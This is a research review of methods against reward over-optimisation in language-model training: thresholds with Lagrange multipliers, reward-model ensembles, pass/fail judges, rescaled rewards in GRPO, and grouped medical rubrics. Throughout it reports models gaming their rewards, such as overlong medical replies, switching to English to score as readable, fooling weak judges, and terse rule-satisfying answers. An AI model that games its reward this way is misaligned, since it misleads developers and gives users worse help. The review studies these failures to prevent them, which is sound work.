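In an early direct test in 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next reply. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the reply's wording matched the real one, allowing for synonyms. The other reward was 1 if a classifier put both replies in the same category of intent, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

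The researchers measured quality by combining six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the real reply and three for variety of language. They chose these metrics because the combined score fell when the model pushed either reward too far. They did not try to model human preferences, so the experiment can show whether constraints prevent over-optimisation, but not whether people would enjoy the conversation more.

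To set the thresholds, the researchers first trained models on one reward at a time and recorded the reward level at which quality peaked. The two rewards were correlated, so the best level of one depended on the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to predict quality from both rewards and set the thresholds at its highest point, which averaged 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These thresholds worked better than those estimated for each reward separately.

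They then compared five ways of using the two rewards:

| Method | What training maximises | Limits on the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Both rewards, with fixed weights | None |
| Distance penalty | Closeness to both thresholds, with fixed weights | None |
| Floors | Closeness to the starting model | Each at or above its threshold |
| Exact targets | Closeness to the starting model | Each equal to its threshold |
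| Ceilings | Both rewards, with fixed weights | Each at or below its threshold |

The last three methods use Lagrange multipliers, which change during training. Exact targets gave the best final quality, slightly ahead of floors, and both beat the weighted sum. With floors, the intent score kept rising past its threshold, which may explain why they did slightly worse than exact targets. With exact targets, a multiplier can become negative, so overshooting reduces the model's reward.

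Ceilings did not do as well, although they seem the most direct way to stop over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability, and in one run the multipliers and scores swung widely. Training pushed both rewards up while the multipliers pushed them back down. The two successful methods avoided this conflict by making closeness to the starting model the main aim, so their success is not evidence that adding ceilings to an ordinary reward works.

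The researchers also trained the weighted sum and the exact-target method for three times as long, with three random seeds each. The exact-target method was more stable. They had chosen the sum's weights for the shorter run, and weights that work well for one length of training can work poorly for another. They did not test floors in these longer runs.

The thresholds had to be accurate. When the researchers lowered them by 10%, quality rose faster at first but levelled off too low. When they raised them by 10% (moving the intent threshold from 0.48 to about 0.53), the model increased the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered.

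The researchers used ten training runs to find the thresholds, the same number they allowed for choosing the sum's weights. They also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run of twice the usual length, and it produced strong results. However, few pairs of thresholds were achievable, so the search may have started near a good pair by luck. All these methods need some access to the measure of true quality, so they would suit a developer who can pay people to judge occasional samples of responses but not every response in training.

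### A threshold on one learned reward

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the exact-target method with a reward model learned from preferences, which is more complex than rewards for word overlap or intent. An 8-billion-parameter "gold" model stood in for human judges and labelled 30,000 examples. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on these examples, then used each proxy to train Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

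The researchers found the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall, repeated this several times, and used the most cautious threshold. Training kept the proxy score close to that threshold, but the gold score continued to change and response lengths varied unpredictably.

A ceiling on the score does not control how a model reaches the permitted score, so training can still replace accurate answers with padding while the score stays the same.

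The experiment had only one reward, so it could not show whether thresholds help to balance several. Dai and colleagues also changed how the method limits its multipliers, because the original version reacted too slowly in their shorter training runs. This change may have caused some of the instability. But they tested the threshold under conditions much closer to the training of real chatbots, where it was not enough.

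Their own method puts a requirement on the text instead of the score. It estimates how likely each token, a word or piece of a word, would be in the reward model's training data. If the probability is below about 1 in 10,000, training gives the token a very low value, to keep the model where its reward is reliable. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons between responses made only of familiar tokens, but on 58% of comparisons involving unfamiliar ones. The gap was smaller in two repeats, at about 9 and 16 percentage points.

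With this method, the gold score kept rising for all three sizes of proxy, while most of the other methods over-optimised. So a minimum requirement can work well when it addresses the reason the proxy fails. This approach still needs a good reward model, and a sentence that looks familiar can still be false.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

Coste and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers train several reward models and use the lowest score any of them gives a response. This applies the rule of maximising the worst objective to different estimates of the same quantity. If three models score a response at 6 and the fourth scores it at 2, its reward is 2, so exploiting errors in the first three models does not raise the reward.

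Dai and colleagues tried this with four reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In one experiment, GPT-4o, instead of human judges, compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Training reward | Halfway through training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
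| Lowest of four reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Penalty for unfamiliar tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Taking the lowest score kept the model from becoming worse than at the start, but the small gain at the halfway point had shrunk by nearly half by the end. The four reward models had learned from the same data, so they probably shared some of the same errors. That would help explain why this ensemble, like those that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, only partly solved the problem. An ensemble of models trained on different data would better test the lowest-score rule.

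### Judges that can cancel a reward

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) used requirements on individual responses at a much larger scale. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on five kinds of task, including chat, coding and resisting harmful requests. They used three reward models across these tasks and chose judges to suit each task. A judge is a program or language model that returns a pass or a fail for each response. For example, the coding judge runs unit tests, and the mathematics judge checks the final answer.

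In the version that did best on coding, the reward follows a simple rule:

- If a response passes every judge, its reward is the estimated probability that it is better than a reference response to the same prompt.
- If it fails any judge, its reward is 0.

A persuasive program with an estimated probability of 0.8 therefore receives a reward of 0 if it fails its tests, while a plainer program with an estimated probability of 0.3 receives 0.3 if it passes. The judges set minimum requirements, and the reward model ranks the responses that meet them. No reward can exceed 1, so a response with an extreme score cannot dominate training.

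The comparison method was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a single reward model for all tasks. The table shows results for coding and safety. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming problems.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Reward with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no worked examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
| HumanEval, four worked examples | 70% | 66% | 71% |
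| MBPP, no worked examples | 51% | 0.2% | 63% |
| MBPP, four worked examples | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Safety violations | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 16% | 12% | 4% |

The first and third rows show very poor results, but the same model solved about two thirds of the HumanEval problems when the prompt included four worked examples, so it could still program. It had probably learned to answer in a way that the reward model scored highly but that failed the tests.

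Xu and colleagues then removed all the judges and kept everything else the same. Performance on the two coding tests without worked examples fell sharply after 180 of the 600 training steps, much as it had under PPO, so the judges had been preventing this collapse.

Adding the judges' verdicts to the reward might also have prevented the collapse, because the unit tests gave training information that the reward model lacked. These results therefore don't show that cancelling the reward was better. The algorithm also mattered, since another version that used the same judges but trained on pairs of passing and failing responses scored only 57% on HumanEval and 51% on MBPP without worked examples.

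Having a judge check a behavior did not guarantee that it improved. Safety violations rose from 3% to 5%, even though a safety judge was used for harmful requests, while refusals of harmless requests fell substantially. Training combined the updates from the five kinds of task using preset weights, so improving performance on one could still worsen it on another.

Safe RLHF (2023) also adds information along with its constraint. It trains a separate cost model on judgements of harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a ceiling. If a language model trained this way is safer than one trained on a single reward, the ceiling, the separate judgements of harm, or both could be responsible.

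### Fixed penalties and ceilings on detected hacking

A fairer test of a constraint would compare it with a fixed penalty that uses the same measurements. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, set up both. Their method repairs a language model that has already learned to hack its reward:

1. Collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after its reinforcement learning.
2. Train a new reward model to tell the two sets apart. Its scores show what the reinforcement learning seems to have favoured.
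3. Break each score into contributions from many separate features of the response.
4. Use a small set of known hacked responses to find the features that contribute unusually much to their scores, and label these as hacking features.
5. Split the reward into a clean part and a hacking part, then retrain the model.

One retraining method maximises the clean part of the reward minus η times the hacking part, where η is a fixed penalty. Another maximises the clean part while using a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to keep the average hacking part below a ceiling, usually 10–20% of its original level. If hacking features originally added 5 points to the average score, the ceiling would be between 0.5 and 1 point.

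Once λ settles, the constrained method, like the reweighted one, maximises the clean part minus a fixed multiple of the hacking part. If a developer set η to that λ, both methods would optimise the same reward. With the constraint, she doesn't have to search for η by trial and error, and she can specify how much hacking she will tolerate instead of how heavily to penalise it.

Beigi and colleagues tested four repairs, including these two, on models that had learned to exploit an artificial proxy, write too much or refuse too often. They report that the repairs consistently reduced hacking while keeping capabilities within 3% of the original model's. One of the four dropped the hacking part from the reward, and another retrained the model on selected good responses. Since these also reduced hacking, much of the benefit probably came from identifying the right features.

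All four repairs require examples of the hack. A ceiling also limits only the average amount of hacking that the features detect, so it would not limit a new exploit that uses other features.

### When the most variable reward dominates

Summing rewards can fail for a simpler reason than a missing constraint. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a popular training method that scores each response against a group of other responses to the same prompt. When there are several rewards, GRPO first adds them up for each response, then subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each response.

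If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ ÷ σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 and readability has one of 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.20 for accuracy and 0.98 for readability. Training will mostly ignore accuracy, although the designer gave both rewards the same nominal weight.

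MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them. Both correlations are then 1/√2, or about 0.71. Multiplying one reward by a hundred would no longer make any difference.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the two methods on translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese was to read. A small Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words. In one example, it answered in simple English instead of Japanese and received a readability score of 0.99. Over the whole test set, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

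Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the translations with those of the untrained models. Training did not use these judgements.

| Model and target language | GRPO win rate | MO-GRPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 71.7% |

Rescaling helped in every case and turned two harmful training runs into useful ones. It used no floors, ceilings or extra judges.

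MO-GRPO still lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. A translation that is 5 points more readable than average and 2 points less accurate has a plain sum of +3, so GRPO reinforces it. After rescaling by the standard deviations above, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so MO-GRPO discourages it. But a translation that is 10 points more readable and 1 point less accurate gets 2 − 1 = +1, so MO-GRPO still reinforces it, whereas a minimum accuracy requirement could reject both translations.

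Giving objectives equal influence is also a choice of weights, and not always a good one. If every response in a group has a safety score between 0.990 and 0.992, rescaling gives those trivial differences as much influence as large differences in usefulness. Designers who care more about one objective still have to give it more weight.

GDPO, published in January 2026, also normalises each reward separately. Another advantage of doing this is that training can reinforce a response more strongly for passing more checks. Suppose a group has two responses, and the first fails checks for both accuracy and format. If the second passes only the accuracy check, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, they are 0 and 2. Normalising the totals by their standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so training reinforces the second response equally in each case. Normalising the rewards separately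 gives it +1 for passing one check and +2 for passing both.

### Constraints or better balancing

Better balancing of the rewards could partly explain the early result with GPT-2. Floors and exact targets adjusted each reward's influence throughout training, while the weighted sum kept it fixed. The researchers chose the sum's weights from ten runs, but they did not test a sum that rescales its rewards automatically.

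The distance penalty used the same thresholds with fixed weights and did worse, but the comparison may have been unfair. The intent threshold of 0.48 was a target for the average score, and it makes little sense as a target for a single reply, which scores either 0 or 1. If the penalty was the squared distance for each reply, as the formula in the paper suggests, it was 0.48², or about 0.23, for a mismatch and 0.52², or about 0.27, for a match. The penalty would then have slightly favoured replies with the wrong intent.

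Balancing the rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because performance also fell when the researchers moved the thresholds by 10% and kept the adaptive weights. The point at which training stopped trying to raise each reward also mattered. This evidence comes from one small model and a quality measure that its designers selected to show over-optimisation.

In the Meta experiment, balancing rewards seems less important than having information about correctness. Coding prompts had only one reward model, so there was no other for it to outweigh. Without the judges, training on these prompts had no direct evidence of whether a program worked, and rescaling the reward would not have provided any.

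The table compares the main results.

| Study | Rule | Model trained | Measure of true quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Floors or exact targets for two rewards | GPT-2 | Six automatic metrics | Better than a weighted sum, but sensitive to the thresholds |
| Dai and colleagues | Exact target for one reward | Alpaca-7B | Gold reward model | Proxy stayed near its target while quality kept changing |
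| Dai and colleagues | Lowest of four reward models | Alpaca-7B | GPT-4o's comparisons | Final win rate of 52%, against 47% with one reward model |
| Xu and colleagues | No reward if any judge fails the response | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Coding and other benchmarks | Prevented a collapse in coding, but safety violations rose |
| Beigi and colleagues | Fixed penalty or ceiling on detected hacking, and two other repairs | Models that had learned to hack | Hacking and capability tests | Less hacking, with capabilities within 3% of the original |
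| Ichihara and colleagues | Sum of rescaled rewards | Three models with about 3 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini's comparisons | Win rates of 68–89%, against 33–66% for a plain sum |

None of these studies had people judge the finished models. Each used a different measure of quality, so comparing the sizes of their improvements would mean little.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving one model the same scores throughout and changing only how training combines them. For example, they could train a small model to write programs that work, are easy to read and run quickly. Every version would receive the same unit-test results and the same scores for readability and speed:

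1. A sum with fixed weights.
2. A sum that rescales each score.
3. The same rescaled sum, with a ceiling on each score.
4. Floors, with multipliers that adapt during training.
5. A sum with fixed weights equal to the average multipliers from version 4.
6. A reward that is 0 if the program fails any test, and otherwise the sum from version 1.

Each version should have the same number of trial runs for choosing its weights or thresholds. The researchers should continue training well past the point where quality first peaks, because a method that only delays over-optimisation would seem to prevent it in a short run. Programmers should judge each program's quality without knowing which version produced it, and should include its security, which none of the rewards would measure.

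Some of the tasks should also be long. In the BioBlue tests of 2025, language models had to keep several quantities near set levels over many steps. They often managed this at first, then began maximising one quantity without limit. Those models were following instructions, without special training for the task, but a model trained with floors or ceilings could also succeed at first and fail later.

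If constraints help because they improve balancing, version 2 should do as well as version 4. If the benefit comes from stopping at the right level, version 2 should peak and then decline while version 3 holds steady. If version 4 does better than version 5, that would show that the weights need to change during training. If the Meta judges helped mainly by adding information, version 1 should do as well as version 6 once both have the test results.

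## Experiments with checklists whose items must hold together

Many requests, such as a request for medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. Developers can instead write a checklist for each request, called a rubric, and have a language model act as judge and mark each item as met or unmet. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items

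Some rubrics also list faults, which lower the reward. When the reward is a sum of points, a medical answer that fails to tell a patient to go to hospital can make up the lost points by mentioning rest and fluids. A conjunctive reward, given only when every item in a group is met, would prevent this within each group.

### Higher scores and worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with rubrics of about 30 items each. It measured the results in two ways on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

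Training on the plain sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave a 10,890-character reply that failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

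The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. For comparison, rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point.

| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
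| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

In ProRubric, the researchers' own method, a generator model sorts the items into two to five groups, each covering one phase of a consultation. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns no credit. The judge reads the paragraph and gives one verdict for the whole group. In the simpler grouped version, the items keep their original wording and the judge decides whether all of them hold.

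Grouping checklist items almost eliminated the reward for naming things, but it did not increase the reward for the most important advice. This is probably because many answers already failed the group containing that advice, so removing the advice did not lower their scores further.

High scores in some groups can also make up for failing another. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the question's 32 checklist items into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that satisfied every group except the one on the emergency would still earn 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%.

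### What grouping recovered

The table gives the results of training Qwen3-4B with different rewards, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
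| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Plain sum, plus one item on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Grouping the items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. ProRubric recovered 10.8. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the plain sum reached 29.5 and ProRubric reached 45.8.

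Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main problem. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical items and gave no weight to duplicates or formatting, but this did not help either. That counts against the defence that the weighted sum failed only because its designers chose bad weights. But the researchers tried only one new set of weights, and in a list of 30 items, the others can still easily outweigh a critical item with triple weight.

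The results are much weaker evidence for strict conjunction. The model did about as well when the judge gave each group partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 3, as when it gave all-or-nothing verdicts. It also did about as well when the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which sets no minimum requirements and leaves the trade-offs to the judge. The researchers therefore do not claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. In none of the rewards that did better without adding a checklist item does the judge mark items separately and add up the marks.

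The strictest version put every item into one group. About two thirds of the sets of eight sampled answers then received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. Coverage was lower than with several groups, as one would expect if successes were too rare, but appropriateness was not lower.

The last row of the table suggests another explanation for the original fall. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This helped the plain sum almost as much as grouping did. The same item raised appropriateness to 43.1 when added to ProRubric and to 44.1 when added to the holistic score. Much of the harm may therefore have come from the rubrics lacking this requirement. The researchers leave the item out of ProRubric because it nearly repeats the clinicians' criteria,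 which makes the test less independent.

### Still below the untrained model

Every model trained on a rubric reward scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, according to the main judge. Answers after ProRubric training averaged 9,800 characters, over three times the original length. In a repeat of the training with regular tests, appropriateness under the plain sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. Under ProRubric, it was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end, so grouping made the decline slower and smaller but did not prevent it.

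A KL penalty worked better with ProRubric than with the plain sum. At a moderate setting, ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the plain sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. At the strongest setting, ProRubric reached 53.6, but the model had barely changed. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points at that setting, but it led by 4.3.

Fine-tuning without a reward did better than any of these. The researchers trained a model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six candidates by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. It did worse on some other measures, including a loss of 5.1 points on a test of graduate-level science. But the result suggests that rubrics can be useful for selecting good answers even when training directly on their sum does harm.

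No clinician read the trained models' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with physicians, where the average physician scores 0.65. On criteria for how complex a response should be, it scored 0.45 against 0.57, which is a concern because the study is about overlong answers. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a fall of only 8.2 points under the plain sum, compared with DeepSeek's 28.1. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek but put simple grouping slightly ahead of ProRubric.

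The researchers also asked judges to compare pairs of answers without seeing any rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the plain sum in 66% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to the one trained with ProRubric in only 33% of comparisons, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. The two judges disagree on whether ProRubric made the model better or worse overall.

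### Other subjects

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing, using four general criteria for appropriateness in every subject. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under the plain sum, so letting items make up for each other is not always harmful. Writing may have differed from the other subjects partly because of what its items ask for. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real content, but in writing it earned nothing detectable. However, naming also earned nothing in science, where appropriateness fell, and the plain sum rewarded unrequested content in all four subjects. The researchers leave open why writing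 improved.

In science, where items require work such as a derivation, grouping the items without rewriting them, or rewriting them one by one, recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which groups the items and rewrites each group, recovered 7.5 points, so both steps seem to matter in science. On ResearchQA, where the answers are broad surveys of research, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the plain sum scored 62.9. A sum suits that task better because a survey that omits one method out of twenty is still useful.

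### Judges that miss a missing part

Joint requirements also depend on whether the judge detects when one fails. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how models exploit judges' mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with a plain weighted sum, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three stronger models checked the verdicts but were not used in training.

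Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three checkers rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's apparent new successes were therefore false. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

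The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits by type, with help from another language model. The most common error, at 32.9%, was crediting an item that required two things when the answer contained only one. Another 21.1% came from accepting an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made each type of error in almost the same proportions.

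This is a particular danger for conjunctive rewards because they combine many small questions into a few compound ones. Faking the hardest item also increases a conjunctive reward more than it increases a sum, as in the earlier example of irrelevant links.

Suppose a model's answers meet every item in a group except the hardest, and the judge wrongly passes that item 40% of the time. The answers then earn 0.4 on average. If the model learned to meet the item half the time, it would earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It would also earn 0.7 if it never met the item but learned to disguise the omission well enough that the judge passed it 70% of the time. If a confident sentence on the right topic is enough to disguise the omission, the model may learn to write one before it learns to meet the item.

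The 32.9% figure is a share of all errors, so we can't use it to work out how much more often judges err on compound items than on simple ones. It is still a good reason to have the judge mark each item separately and let a program check whether the whole group passed. ProRubric instead asks the judge for a single verdict on each group. Separate marks would avoid the compound question, but larger groups would be wrongly rejected more often.

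Even after training with the strong judge, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, because the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to failures that the rubrics did not mention, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the item scores. These explanations are compatible, since adding an item and grouping the existing ones each recovered part of the loss.

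### A conjunction of the wrong things

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, describe a strict conjunctive reward that failed badly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, an existing set of requests with rules about wording and format that a program can check. One request required quotations nested at least three levels deep. The reward was 1 if the answer followed every rule and 1/256 otherwise, regardless of whether the answer dealt with the request.

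The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. Some answers at step 180 contained little except the words the rules required, and later ones included empty headings or one phrase repeated many times. In the first 180 steps, the model's score on IFBench, a test with similar rules, rose from 0.270 to 0.430, while its score on AdvancedIF, which also tests content, fell from 0.392 to 0.374.

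The judges were right that the answers satisfied every rule, but none of the rules required a useful answer. Requiring an answer to pass every rule may also have encouraged short answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to break one. If every sentence had an independent 2% chance of breaking a rule, an answer of 20 sentences would pass 67% of the time and an answer of three sentences 94%. Medical checklists encouraged longer answers instead, because they rewarded mentioning more things.

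Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on their own data, in which a judge also checks whether the text covers the required content. Median answers stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no short answer received a high score. The reward was a weighted average, so an answer didn't have to satisfy every item. The comparison changed both the items and the way of combining them, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that averaging the right items can be much safer than requiring an answer to satisfy every item on a list that lacks them.

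### Gates and prerequisites

A gate makes the whole reward depend on a few essential items, whereas ProRubric makes each group depend on its own essential items. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. They labelled each checklist item as essential or additional. The reward is 0 if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if at least two essential items are only partly met. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of all the scores.

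Suppose the correct final answer is essential and has a weight of 0.4, and two additional items have weights of 0.3 each. Under a plain sum, a response that gets the answer wrong but meets both additional items scores 0.6, while a response with only the correct answer scores 0.4. With the gate, they score 0 and 0.4.

The researchers compared their method with a standard reward for correct final answers, using three sets of training data. Scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, and the model scored 73.5 before training.

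| Training data | Final answers only | Gated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These modest gains cannot be attributed to the gate, because the method also added checklist items, rescaled the scores and used a specially trained judge. The checking method may have mattered as much. Where possible, the judge only extracted a value from the response, without seeing the correct value, and a program compared the two. In a test with deliberately bad responses, the judge wrongly credited 11.5% of those that never gave a final answer, compared with 15.1% without the program.

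Some checklist items make sense only if another item is met. For example, an explanation of why a dose is safe is worthless if the dose is wrong. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (June 2026), Lv and colleagues use a graph to record which items are prerequisites for others. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the graph prevents items from earning credit when their prerequisites are unmet.

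A graph can assign credit more precisely than a group. If an answer gives the right dose without an explanation, a graph can still give credit for the dose, while a strict group would give none. If the dose is wrong, both can withhold credit for the explanation. However, a graph requires someone to annotate the relations between items, which ProRubric does not.

### Leaving items out at random

A summed score can also become harder to exploit without requiring any items to hold together. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the items from each rubric at every training step. They scored all the sampled answers to a request on the same remaining items, so the scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the trained models on separate benchmarks.

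When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on all checklist items, the stronger judge's score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Dropping about half the items (dropout) raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Peak scores in medicine were similar with and without dropout, so the main benefit there was a slower decline. Scores still declined with dropout, and in science the model lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

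With dropout, a high score on one item can still make up for a low score on another. Yang and colleagues show that, before the scores are standardised, dropout changes only the scale of the average comparison between answers. It also adds noise, most of all for an answer whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted item. If their explanation is right, part of the problem with a fixed rubric is that the same trick works at every step, whether or not the rubric is a sum. They treat the explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

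Dropout is less effective when a checklist contains near-copies of an item. If two items cover almost the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Dropping similar items together removes both 50% of the time, and in the experiments this further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Dropout also did better than POW3R, a method that gives more weight to items on which the sampled answers differ most. POW3R's average medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the ordinary sum. Unlike rescaling whole rewards so that none dominates, POW3R concentrates training on particular items, perhaps including those the model is learning to exploit. However, the researchers ran each setting only once, and dropping half the medical items made no difference with the smallest model.

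### When to require items jointly

Joint requirements make the most sense when an answer with one part missing is nearly worthless, as when a medical answer omits an urgent referral. They also need a checklist that covers the purpose of the request, a judge that can recognise a missing part, and a model that succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. Even for urgent medical questions, a strict rule may be necessary for only one or two items. Giving no reward to answers that omit the referral would reduce the car-accident answer's reward from 75% to 0, without requiring every detail about tests and communication to be right.

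The evidence that grouping helps comes mainly from the ProRubric experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues, LIFT, Rubric Dropout and the studies of gated rewards did not repeat the central comparison, which keeps the items the same and changes only the grouping. An independent team should repeat it with a different family of models and have clinicians judge the answers without knowing which reward produced them. The team should also test a gate on the critical items and have a program combine separate marks, so that a judge's failure to notice a missing part doesn't decide the result. If one holistic mark again did as well as both, developers would have little reason to insist that every item hold.
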